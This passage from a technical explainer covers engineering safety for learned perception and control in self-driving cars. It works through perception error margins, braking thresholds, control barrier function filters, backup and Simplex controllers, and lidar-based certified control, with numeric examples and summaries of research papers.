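In return, the set can include differences that are hard to express as a distance. One description may show a pedestrian standing still and another may show the same pedestrian walking, so the car has to allow for both. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may slow the car's progress and leave the trade-off to future work. Their method also works only if the detector's uncertainty is calibrated.

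*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a related measure, "incurred severity". It compares the worst harm the car could cause when relying on the tested perception system with the worst it could cause when relying on a reference system. The measure gives more weight to mistaking a pedestrian for a pole than to confusing two kinds of van. The published case study covered classification errors but not position errors or uncertainty about whether an object exists.

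### From one decision to an hour of driving

The 1% threshold in the worked case applies to a single decision. A regulator is more likely to ask about collisions per hour, and converting the per-decision threshold to an hourly rate depends on how long each error lasts.

Suppose the example car follows another vehicle 20 times an hour, for 10 s each time. It checks the gap on every frame, or 300 times per encounter, and each check has a 1% chance of an error that makes the required gap too short.

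| How long an error lasts | Chance of at least one error in an encounter | Encounters affected per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 19 |
| 1 s | about 10% | about 2 |
| The whole encounter | 1% | 0.2 |

In the first row, the probability of passing 300 independent checks without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If errors last 1 s, there are only ten independent chances for an error, and if an error lasts the whole encounter, there is only one.

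In every row, the required distance is too short for about 2 s per hour in total, even though the last row looks the safest. A single bad frame does little harm because the real gap can hardly change in 33 ms, but an error that lasts 10 s gives the car time to close up to the wrong distance and stay there. A builder who counts only how often errors occur will therefore rank these cases in the wrong order.

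To estimate collisions, the builder also needs to know how often the front car brakes hard enough for a short gap to risk a collision. If the front car brakes at its limit in one encounter in a thousand, or once every 50 hours, and there is a 1% chance that the gap is too short at that moment, a potential collision occurs once every 5,000 hours. This assumes that hard braking and detector errors are unrelated. If low sun makes drivers brake late and also raises the chance of a detector error to 10% when they do, a potential collision occurs once every 500 hours.

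*The missing link* (2021) works through such a conversion, estimating one kind of dangerous misperception separately for ordinary conditions and for crowds. Crowds make up at most 4.3% of the cases but account for 89% of the estimated misperception rate, because errors are about 180 times as likely in them. After further factors are included, the bound on the risk is 2.2 in ten million. That figure covers only one pattern of misperception, and the paper leaves the contribution of all others to be added as an unknown.

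When the risk changes from moment to moment, the builder can add it up over time. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) does this for cars joining traffic at a junction by calculating the chance of getting through a period without an accident. A steady rate of 0.1% per second gives a risk of about 1% over 10 s. In *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, Bernhard and Knoll (2021) instead measure the risk of violating the envelope over driving time, which is easier to compare with how a car behaves over a long test.

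### The cost of too much caution

Bernhard and Knoll chose a risk limit because strict safety envelopes make a car inefficient in dense traffic. In the worked case, lengthening the gap from 42 to 49 m cuts lane capacity from about 2,300 cars an hour to 2,000, and lengthening it to 56 m cuts capacity to about 1,770.

A large margin can also make a machine stop. In *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) found that a robot allowing for errors in its estimated position could get stuck at a narrow passage even when a safe path through it existed. A car that stops in a traffic lane for the same reason becomes an obstacle to other vehicles.

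Needless hard braking endangers people in the vehicles behind. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues account for this risk in a framework that adapts a car's driving limits to keep accidents, injuries and deaths within set rates. They simulate a trade-off between the risk of hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road and the risk of being hit by a following vehicle. Distinguishing several levels of injury improved safety in the simulation, because a minor rear-end collision should not count the same as a fatal one.

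Some perception errors don't justify a reaction. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes a failure reported by a perception monitor and constructs another plausible version of the scene. It then compares the planned path's risk in the two versions to decide whether the car needs a safety manoeuvre. A small error in the position of a cyclist ahead may change the risk much more than a large error in the position of a car on the far side of a barrier, which may not change it at all.

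### When to brake for a doubtful obstacle

The detector may also be unsure whether there is an obstacle at all. Let p be the probability that it is real, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the example car receives 1,000 doubtful reports with well-calibrated scores. Of these, 900 have a score of 2%, 80 a score of 20% and 20 a score of 90%, so 52 of the reported obstacles are real. At 30 m/s, the penalty for missing an obstacle is 900 units. The penalty for needless braking is 9 units if the road behind is clear, and 100 if a lorry is close behind. At 10 m/s with a clear road behind, the penalty is 100 units for a missed obstacle and 3 for needless braking.

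| Brake at a score of at least | Real obstacles missed | Needless stops | Cost at 30 m/s, clear behind | Cost at 30 m/s, lorry behind | Cost at 10 m/s, clear behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 948 | 8,532 | 94,800 | 2,844 |
| 20% | 18 | 66 | 16,794 | 22,800 | 1,998 |
| 90% | 34 | 2 | 30,618 | 30,800 | 3,406 |

At 30 m/s with a clear road behind, the car should brake at a score of 2%, because the formula gives a threshold of 1%. At 10 m/s a collision does less harm, and the threshold rises to about 3%. A lorry close behind raises it to 10%. The harm values used here are invented, and real ones require a judgement about how much weight to give each person's safety. A designer might well refuse to let a tailgating lorry make the car less likely to brake for a pedestrian, and instead have the car keep a longer gap ahead so that it can brake more gently.

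The formula also assumes that the car must decide immediately. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the example car has to send the braking command 38 m before an obstacle. If a doubtful report appears at 80 m, the car has 2.1 s to spare, enough for about 60 more frames. It can wait for better evidence before braking hard and lower its threshold as the spare time runs out. At 30 m/s, the car has to send the command more than 82 m before the obstacle, so a report at 80 m leaves no time to wait.

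### Slowing down and looking again

Gentle braking is often less disruptive than a hard stop or a permanently larger margin. If the example car slows at 2 m/s² for the first second after the doubtful report, it still has 1.6 s left before it must brake hard, compared with 1.1 s if it keeps its speed. Traffic behind can easily adjust to this slowing. Van Dolderen similarly gets a robot through narrow gaps by combining a smaller margin with a lower speed.

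*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) calculates how fast a robot may travel when each look at a dangerous area might fail to detect it. If each look detects the danger 70% of the time and the looks are independent, all three of three looks miss it 2.7% of the time, and all five of five miss it 0.24% of the time. A robot that needs five looks per metre and captures 30 frames a second can therefore travel at up to 6 m/s.

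In practice, detectors tend to miss an object several times in a row, so a second look helps more if the viewing angle, exposure or sensor changes. Ancha and colleagues (2021) used a light curtain, a sensor that software can aim at chosen places, and directed it at random locations to find the nearest obstacles. Because the locations were random, they could prove a minimum probability of detecting an obstacle. They tested the method with moving pedestrians and in simulation.

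A robot arm can also reduce its uncertainty by touching things. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), a planned movement failed a safety check because the robot's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain, but the same plan passed after a probing action narrowed that uncertainty. A car has fewer ways to probe, though it can move slightly within its lane to see past the vehicle ahead.

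### Objects that may not exist

The software must decide how to treat a possible object until a second look confirms it or rules it out. Averaging the possible clear distances is a mistake. If there is a 30% chance of a stopped car 50 m ahead and otherwise 80 m of clear road, the average is 71 m, which is 21 m too long if the stopped car is there. Under a 1% risk threshold, the example car must plan for 50 m and slow from 28 to about 21 m/s on a dry road. It can speed up again once the chance of a stopped car falls below 1%.

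Discarding every object with a low or missing score is just as unsafe. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), 89 detections (9.1%) had no usable confidence score. The system kept them and assigned them the greatest uncertainty, because dropping them would have removed real obstacles from its calculations.

The same study warns against setting the margin from confidence alone. Its detector was most confident about the class of object that was closest and most dangerous, so a margin that shrank as confidence rose would have been smallest for that class. Obstacle positions explained about four times as much of the variation in the system's risk score as confidence did. A builder should first calculate the basic distance from speed, braking and position, and can then use confidence to widen the margin.

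## Filtering the learned controller's commands

A margin protects the car only if the car brakes before using it up, and a learned controller may brake too late. A safety filter sits between the controller and the brakes. For each command the controller proposes, the filter sends the brakes the nearest command that satisfies the constraint. If the controller is already braking hard enough, the filter passes its command on unchanged.

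The run-time constraint can't do this in its original form because it only tests whether the car is safe now. If the car accelerates until the test fails, it has no spare distance left. The filter therefore needs a rule limiting how fast the spare distance shrinks.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers often write this rule with a control barrier function, h, a function of the machine's state that is non-negative when the state is safe. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition that commands must meet. In its simplest form it is

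dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a rate that the designer chooses (unrelated to the failure rate α in conformal prediction). h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero. With α = 0.5 per second, h can fall by at most half every 1.4 s, so it never becomes negative. h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition.

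Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposed command. If the filter can adjust both steering and braking, finding that command is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For a single constraint, *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) gives a formula for the solution, which keeps the proposed command if it satisfies the condition and otherwise corrects it by just enough to do so.

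### The filter for the example car

For the example car, h is the gap to a stopped vehicle minus the stopping distance:

h = gap − v·t − v²/(2b)

The gap shrinks at speed v. If the car's acceleration is a, the reaction distance v·t grows at a·t and the braking distance at v·a/b, so

dh/dt = −v − a·(t + v/b)

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ (α·h − v) / (t + v/b)

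At 30 m/s on a dry road with a gap of 100 m, h is 10 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is (5 − 30)/5.5, or −4.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. The filter raises a braking command of 2 m/s² from the learned controller to 4.5 m/s² and passes on a command of 6 m/s² unchanged. The 7.8 m error margin calculated earlier reduces h to 2.2 m and raises the minimum braking to about 5.3 m/s². The example assumes that the detector found the stopped car at 100 m, which is beyond its reliable range.

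The choice of α decides how early the filter steps in. The table shows the minimum braking at 30 m/s.

| Gap | h | Minimum braking, α = 0.5 | Minimum braking, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 60 m | 0 | none |
| 120 m | 30 m | 2.7 m/s² | none |
| 100 m | 10 m | 4.5 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 95 m | 5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| 90 m | 0 m | 5.5 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |

A small α makes the car brake early and gently, while a large one delays intervention in the learned controller's commands. But with a large α, the minimum deceleration climbs from zero to 5.5 m/s² over the last 15 m, which the car covers in half a second. Since the brakes take 0.25 s to build up force, a designer would have little reason to choose an α much larger than this.

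When the detector reports nothing, the gap is the 80 m that the car can treat as clear by day. This limit moves forward with the car, so the gap doesn't shrink and the −v drops out of the formula. The car may then accelerate at up to 4.8 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s and up to 0.6 m/s² at 27 m/s. It may not accelerate at all at 28.1 m/s, the highest safe speed found earlier for a dry day.

Following another car is harder because h also depends on how fast the front car is slowing. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s with a gap of 42 m, a filter designed as if the front car were always braking at its limit would command 4.7 m/s² of braking even in steady traffic. The filter therefore has to use the front car's measured acceleration, and the reaction-time term has to cover the delay in detecting a change.

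### Allowing for bounded perception error

The filter calculates h from the detector's estimates. Subtracting a margin from h corrects for part of the error, but speed also appears elsewhere in the condition. Dean and colleagues introduced the measurement-robust control barrier function to cover the whole condition. If the error is never larger than ε, a command u must satisfy

dh/dt − ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|) ≥ −α·h

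with h and dh/dt calculated from the estimated state. The three L values are the steepest rates at which the parts of the condition change with the state: L₁ for the vehicle's own motion, L₂ for α·h, and L₃ for the command's effect on h. The last is multiplied by the size of the command because, if the filter misjudges how much braking helps, the mistake grows with the braking. This term turns the quadratic program into a slightly harder kind of problem, a second-order cone program, which computers can still solve efficiently.

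For the example car, with errors of up to 5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, applying this method to each error separately raises the minimum braking from about 5.3 to 5.4 m/s². But the published condition uses a single error bound, ε, for the whole state, so the result depends on the units. In metres and metres per second, ε is about 5, so the filter allows for a speed error of 5 m/s and requires braking of about 9.5 m/s², which the car can't achieve. A builder should rescale the quantities or bound each error separately.

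Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to stay balanced. When they offset its measured tilt by a constant 0.2, the robot left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. They got the same result when they estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed maximum of 0.2, so the guarantee briefly lapsed, though the robot stayed safe. These were single demonstration runs, so they don't give a failure rate.

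The same paper derives the largest error that a given barrier function can tolerate, and uses it to calculate how much training data the perception model needs around each state. States with less tolerance need more examples, and under the paper's error model, halving the tolerance requires at least four times as many. The derivation puts no limit on the size of the command, so a car with limited braking force tolerates less error than the formula gives.

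When the error exceeds the bound, the filter can keep classifying the car as safe until it crashes. Suppose the example car's detector overestimates every distance by 15 m, but its filter allows for only 7.8 m. Starting at 30 m/s with a reported gap of 100 m to a stopped car, the example car brakes exactly as the filter requires. It hits the stopped car at about 6.6 m/s, while the filter's calculated h is still above zero.

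### Statistical bounds inside the filter

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues calculated ε from data for a simulated one-tenth-scale car that estimated its position from 64 noisy laser readings. They placed a grid of points over the area where the car would drive and calculated a conformal error bound at each point. For ε, the filter used the largest of these bounds plus an allowance for positions between grid points, a total of 0.34 m for a failure rate of 25%.

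With a robust filter, the car avoided the walls of a 1.5 m wide hallway in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for an ordinary filter that made no allowance for error in the estimates. The robust filter in effect kept the car 0.35 m from each wall, leaving it a strip 0.8 m wide.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It gives a 75% probability of safety for only one interval between perception updates. Over ten intervals the guaranteed probability falls below 6%, and each run lasted 30 s. The actual safety rate was higher, probably because most errors are smaller than the largest bound and an error matters only when the car is near a wall.

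The bound in the filter can also vary with the state. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses a calibrated interval that varies in this way to make the control less conservative. Walia and colleagues instead use a belief barrier function, calculated from the estimated state and its uncertainty. It requires the average of the worst cases, for example the worst 5%, to be safe. At 5%, with normally distributed errors, this subtracts about 2.1 standard deviations from the estimated margin, or 6.2 m if the standard deviation is 3 m. Their version lets the noise vary with the state, and in two simple simulations it was safer and less conservative than one with fixed noise.

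### A margin that grows on unfamiliar input

All these bounds come from data that resembles the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) widens the margin when a measurement looks unlike the training data. It first gives each measurement an uncertainty score. One way to compute the score is to measure how much several separately trained networks disagree. Another, SCOD, needs only one network and compares that network's sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

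They then find the largest ratio of error to score in calibration data with known answers. On the road, the margin is this ratio multiplied by the current score. If the ratio were 10 m per unit of score, a clear image with a score of 0.2 would get a 2 m margin and a foggy one with a score of 0.8 would get 8 m.

The perception network of a simulated small car was trained on small round obstacles and tested on large squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs for each filter.

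| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second test, a four-legged robot whose network had trained on clear views of a sphere approached a cube in simulated fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs using the ordinary filter and in none using either version of ATOM-CBF.

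The ordinary filter in these tests had no error margin, so the tests don't show that an adaptive margin is better than a generous fixed one. The SCOD version's margin covered the true distance error only 21% of the time. The condition the safety proof depends on was therefore false for most measurements, and Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance. The results also depend on tuning. When they kept a few outliers in the calibration data, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%. If the network is wrong about an obstacle but the uncertainty score is low, the margin stays small.

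### Limited brakes, late commands and the filter's own delay

As long as h is non-negative, the example car's filter requires braking of at most v/(t + v/b), which is always less than b, the most the brakes can deliver. But h can become negative without warning. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s when it first detects a stopped vehicle 80 m ahead, h is −10 m and the filter requires 6.4 m/s², slightly more than the brakes can deliver. Overestimating b is worse. On a wet road, at the same speed and with a gap of 100 m, a filter that still used 6 m/s² for b would require 4.5 m/s², but the brakes could deliver only 3 m/s². The car would hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s even if the brakes acted at once.

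If no command satisfies the condition, a basic optimisation program returns no answer. Designers therefore often add a slack variable, an amount by which the filter may violate the condition at a heavy penalty. Dean and colleagues did this and noted that the relaxed filter doesn't necessarily enforce the constraint. A builder should record every use of slack and treat a large amount as a reason to start a fallback.

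The condition also assumes that a command takes effect immediately. Suppose the example car, travelling at 20 m/s, confirms a stopped car 43 m ahead, so that h is almost exactly zero. It can travel for another 0.37 s, or about 7 m, before it brakes fully. It then has 36 m left and needs 33 m to stop, so the v·t term has reserved enough distance. If a designer removed that term because the filter runs on every frame, the filter would accept a gap of 33 m and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Alternatively, the designer can calculate h for the predicted state when the command takes effect, then reduce the v·t term to avoid counting the delay twice.

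Between camera frames, the filter uses the last measured gap. At 30 m/s and 30 frames a second, the gap shrinks by 1 m between frames, which changes the required braking by only 0.09 m/s². At five updates a second, the change is 0.55 m/s². Yang and colleagues hold each command until the next update and add the distance the car could travel before then to the error bound. Their formula also gives the latest safe time for that update, so a larger allowance allows slower perception but leaves fewer permitted commands. A new measurement can also shift the estimate suddenly, and Walia and colleagues note that this may put a system outside the safe set even though every earlier command satisfied the condition.

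The filter also needs computing time. The example car has 8 ms left in each frame, and the one-line formula for braking takes almost none of it. Filters that simulate manoeuvres can take from a few milliseconds to half a second, and a half-second delay would double the car's reaction time.

### Backup controllers

A filter can avoid running out of permitted commands by always keeping a safe backup manoeuvre available. The designer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking in a straight line, and a backup set of states that are safe indefinitely under that controller, such as standing still clear of traffic. At each step, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre and permits only commands after which the machine could still reach the backup set without violating a constraint.

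For the example car approaching a stopped vehicle, this method gives the stopping-distance rule again. It is more useful for machines whose escape maneuver can't be written as a short formula.

If the estimated state is wrong, the simulated manoeuvre starts from the wrong place. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts an envelope around the simulated path, wide enough to contain the true path, and requires the whole envelope to be safe. An initial error can grow along the path, just as the speed error added to the example car's margin.

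The backup controller's command is provably safe and within the actuators' limits, so a safe command always exists. The optimisation can still fail to find a solution, in which case the filter hands control to the backup, though this never happened in the reported simulations. The proof assumes that the estimation error stays within a known bound and that the model of the machine's motion is exact, which it would not be on a patch of ice.

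### Choosing among several manoeuvres

One backup may not suit every situation. The example car can't stop in time if it is travelling at 30 m/s and a stopped vehicle is 80 m ahead. But it can move 2 m sideways in 1 s by accelerating at 4 m/s², so it could go around the vehicle if the next lane were free.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a library of manoeuvres. The filter simulates each one a few seconds ahead and discards those that violate a constraint. From the rest, it selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest choice of commands. The machine doesn't carry out this manoeuvre. The filter uses it only to define which commands are permitted, and then finds the permitted command nearest to the proposed one.

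They tested the method on a simulated car travelling at 10 m/s on a three-lane highway, with one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. The ice reduced the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.25.

| Filter | Manoeuvres available | Runs that failed | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four filters with one manoeuvre | stop | 62–78% | 0.2–23 ms |
| Best filter with one manoeuvre | change to the right lane | 14% | 4 ms |
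| Library, choosing the smallest change to the command | stop, left, right, continue | 34% | 19 ms |
| Earlier filter with several backups | stop, left, right, continue | 0% | 494 ms |
| Policy Library CBF | stop, left, right, continue | 0% | 6 ms |

The third row shows a risk in the basic idea of a safety filter. A filter that changes the proposed command as little as possible at each step can delay an evasive manoeuvre until there is no room for it. In another test, a hospital robot had to leave a corridor before a stretcher arrived. The smallest-change filter succeeded in 1 of 100 cases and Policy Library CBF in 86. In 12 of Policy Library CBF's other 14 cases, the robot collided or the filter found no solution.

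If every manoeuvre fails the check, the filter applies the one that comes closest to passing, with no guarantee of safety. If a manoeuvre passes, the simulation shows that it is safe only for the period simulated, which is 3 s on the highway. Kim and colleagues can guarantee safety beyond that period only if every manoeuvre in the library is a proven backup and the conditions don't change.

The guarantee also depends on the perceived safe set, the region the sensors have shown to be clear. Kim and colleagues assume that another method has already shrunk this region enough to allow for perception errors. If the detector misses a stopped car, the filter may select a lane change into it. The real-world tests don't cover this risk, because a motion-capture system gave a wheeled robot the positions of the people around it, and a drone avoided virtual obstacles. In the ice test, the filter had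 the correct friction value as soon as the car reached the patch, whereas the estimators Ojala compared were often wrong by 0.1 or more.

### Reachability analysis

The methods so far may forbid some states from which the machine could still avoid a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is used to find every state from which a collision can be avoided. The usual program divides the possible states into a grid and marks the collision states as unsafe. It then works backwards in time, marking a state as unsafe if every available command leads to an unsafe state, and stops when the unsafe region no longer grows. To allow for disturbances, it assumes the worst one at each step. A filter can then pass the learned controller's commands unchanged until the machine reaches the edge of the unsafe region.

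The number of grid points rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 values for each quantity, gap and speed alone need 10,000 points. Kim and colleagues' car model has eight quantities and would need 10¹⁶ points, too many to store. They used reachability only to check their filter on a simple robot whose state has four quantities. A stored result is quick to look up, but it applies only to the grip and obstacles assumed in the calculation.

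| Method | What it guarantees if the model and error bounds hold | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Safety for as long as a permitted command exists | A formula or one small optimisation per step |
| Backup controller | Safety, with a permitted command always available | One simulated manoeuvre and one optimisation per step |
| Policy library | Safety for the simulated period, or longer with proven backups | Many simulated manoeuvres, 2–23 ms per step on a laptop |
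| Reachability on a grid | The full set of states from which avoidance is possible, to the grid's accuracy | A long calculation in advance that grows exponentially with the number of state quantities |

The barrier function is enough for the example car's braking, since reachability would only reproduce the braking-distance formula. Reachability is more useful for checking a simplified model before release, where it can show how many safe states are ruled out by a filter that needs less computation.

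### Correcting what the controller sees

A filter can also correct the controller's input instead of its commands. In effect, Miao and colleagues did this when they passed the most dangerous plausible state to a driving controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches on simulated delivery drones. About 65 aircraft flew crossing and merging routes, each with a learned controller that chose every second whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. Two aircraft within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision.

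Zongo and Wei added errors of up to 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed to the satellite positioning, always in the direction that best hid the danger. Both filters first calculated the worst traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The action filter then tested the three possible commands with a barrier function and selected the permitted one closest to the controller's choice. The observation filter gave the worst-case situation to the learned controller and used the command it returned.

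Filtering actions gave no measurable improvement. Filtering observations reduced near collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode. But with accurate positioning, it increased them from 0.02 to 0.08, because the controller was reacting to aircraft that seemed up to 84 m closer than they were. The filter also needs a realistic estimate of the possible error. When it was set to allow for only a tenth of the maximum error, near collisions were still frequent when the actual error reached a quarter of the maximum.

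Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier function covered only the next second, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, so overriding one command could disrupt the whole sequence. When the assumed error was largest and there was little real degradation, the action filter overrode almost every command without making the aircraft safer.

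They don't conclude that action filters are useless in general. They designed the barrier function by hand, added it to a controller that had trained without it, and gave it only three commands to choose from. A car that only has to brake for a stopped vehicle is a much simpler case. They also point out that an action filter can provide a provable limit whatever the controller does, which a certification authority may require. But in their tests, near collisions continued even though a permitted command almost always existed, so at least one assumption behind the guarantee must have failed, perhaps the assumption that the other aircraft would hold its speed for the next second.

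The example car could use both methods. When the detector reports a gap of 100 m, the car would give its planner a gap of 92 m so that it starts braking earlier, and would keep the barrier function as a final limit on the command. Zongo and Wei didn't test this combination. It requires a controller that takes distances as input, so it can't be used with an end-to-end network that takes only camera images.

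## Checking an end-to-end controller independently

A filter needs the distance to the obstacle, and an end-to-end network that outputs only steering and braking commands doesn't provide it. Training the network to output a list of objects as well is an easy fix, but the list and the commands would then come from the same processing of the same image. If the network fails to distinguish a stopped car from the background, it doesn't command braking and also omits the car from its list, so the filter lets the command through. Adding a second detector doesn't help if it misses the same car. The builder needs an independent checker, which is a simpler component that is separate from the learned controller and can reject or override its commands.

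### Switching while recovery is still possible

Aircraft engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simple one. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The general form of this design is the Simplex architecture, in which two controllers run in parallel and a switching rule decides which of them controls the machine. One performs well but may contain parts that nobody can verify, such as neural networks, while the other is simple enough for engineers to verify.

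To write the rule, engineers first define a safe region, the set of states that exclude collisions and other unacceptable outcomes. They then find a smaller recovery region inside it, the set of states from which the simple controller can always take over and keep the machine safe. The simple controller takes over at the edge of the recovery region, while the machine is still well inside the safe region.

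For the example car, the simple controller could be a program that brakes fully in a straight line. The table shows what happens if the program takes over at different distances from a stopped car when the example car is travelling at 20 m/s. The figures include the 5 m that the example car travels while its brakes build up force.

| Distance left at the switch | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
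| 75 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 40 m | stops in time | hits at 14 m/s |
| 30 m | hits at 10 m/s | hits at 16 m/s |
| 20 m | hits at 15 m/s | hits at 18 m/s |
| 10 m | hits at 18 m/s | hits at 19 m/s |

At 20 m, the car is one second from the crash, and braking can only reduce the impact speed. The edge of the recovery region is the braking point given earlier, 38 m away on the dry road and 72 m on the wet one. A checker that runs ten times a second has to switch up to 2 m before that point, because the car keeps moving between checks.

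The designer also has to decide when the network gets control back. If the network regains control as soon as the gap is long enough, the two controllers may alternate several times a second, so the gap required to hand control back should be longer than the gap that triggers the takeover.

Simplex alone doesn't solve the example car's problem. In its standard form, only the controller has a backup, and both controllers rely on the same perception software. Chow and colleagues conclude that this software is therefore part of the trusted base, the parts that must work for the system to be safe. In a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and more error-prone than control, so the design protects the car against the less likely fault.

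### A simple detector with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to obstacle detection. The learned detector keeps supplying the planner, while an older, hand-written lidar algorithm looks for obstacles in parallel. Because the algorithm follows explicit geometric rules, Bansal and colleagues could work out what it is bound to detect and what it may miss. If it finds an obstacle on a collision course and the learned detector hasn't reported it, the system takes corrective action. They tested the design in simulation. It covers only missed obstacles, so it doesn't help when a car detects a cyclist but wrongly predicts their path.

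A builder can calculate such a limit for this algorithm, but nobody can calculate one from the weights of a neural network. As a simplified example, suppose the example car carries a lidar whose rows of beams are 0.2° apart, and the algorithm reports anything upright that at least three rows hit. At 80 m the rows are 28 cm apart, so the algorithm will find any object at least 84 cm tall. At 40 m, that height falls to 42 cm. A car is tall enough at either distance, but a lost tyre lying flat on the road is too low. If the builder wants protection against objects 40 cm tall, the detection range is 38 m, and the safe-speed formula gives about 18 m/s on a dry road.

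The calculation assumes that the object reflects enough light and that the road is flat. Very dark surfaces return fewer points, and a crest in the road can hide the lower part of a car.

The drawback of simple rules is false alarms. A geometric algorithm that reports anything upright will also report spray from a lorry or a drifting plastic bag. If it produced a false obstacle in one sweep out of 100,000, at ten sweeps a second, the car would brake hard unnecessarily about once every three hours. Requiring two sweeps in a row would help against random noise, but not against spray, which hangs in the air for longer than a tenth of a second. It would also delay braking by one sweep, which adds 3 m to the stopping distance at 30 m/s.

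Chow and colleagues considered a checker with its own simplified perception and rejected it for this reason. They want a checker to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary ("honest"), and to keep the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions ("sound"). Automatic emergency braking is not sound because it may brake too late. The RSS rules for safe distances can be both honest and sound, but they rely on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

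In their example, a simple checker can't tell snowflakes from solid objects, so it needs a threshold for how many lidar points must be close before it brakes. With a threshold of 10% of the points, it may miss a motorcycle, but with one low enough to detect the motorcycle, it will brake for snow on an empty road.

This argument is strong for a car that has to drive in all weather, but weaker for one with a narrow operating domain. The example car drives at 3 m/s in a fenced yard, where an occasional needless stop would be tolerable, and its owner could park it when it snows.

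### Evidence that a small checker can verify

Certified control keeps the checker simple by leaving the harder task, finding good evidence that an action is safe, to the main controller's complex software. The main controller must send the checker a certificate with every proposed action. The certificate contains the action, the sensor readings that support it, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The checker approves the action only if the readings prove that it is safe.

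For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that nothing stood between the lidar and the surface that reflected the beam. The checker tests whether the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, span the width and height of a lane, and are dense enough that no obstacle could go undetected between them.

In snow, the main controller can use any algorithm to remove the snowflakes, because the checker doesn't rely on that algorithm being correct. Each snowflake blocks only a few beams, so removing its points leaves small gaps. If the controller misclassified a motorcycle as snow and removed its points, the gap would be large enough to fail the density test, because a motorcycle blocks every beam across its width. The controller can't fill the gap with fabricated points, because the lidar signs its readings cryptographically.

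The checker's small size matters because verification takes a lot of work. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A second paper on the design, *Certified Control* (2021), includes a formal verification of the lidar certificate.

Chow and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car and used confetti as snow. They also built a certificate for lane markings and tested it on the small car and in simulation with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. A third version combined camera and lidar data to check that the supposed lane lines lay flat on the ground. These tests show that the checks can run in real time on a small vehicle, but they give little evidence of how often a full-sized car would stop needlessly in a blizzard. In heavy enough snow,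 too few lidar beams would get through to make any valid certificate.

The distance is also a problem. The lidar on the small car had 16 rows, 2° apart. The rows are 35 cm apart at 10 m but 2.8 m apart at 80 m, so a car could fit between two of them. The example car would need a much finer lidar, but it has only a camera. A camera image does not measure distance directly, so a checker that used one to verify a distance would need complex perception of its own.

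A separate program can produce the certificate for an end-to-end network by choosing the signed readings. Because the checker relies only on those readings, a bug in the program can cause needless stops but can't make a blocked road pass the test. The program needs the network's intended path. If the network outputs only a steering angle, the program has to calculate the path from that angle and the car's speed. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, a point 40 m ahead on the road lies 4 m to the side of the car's present heading. That is more than the width of a lane, so a checker that looked straight ahead would examine the wrong lane.

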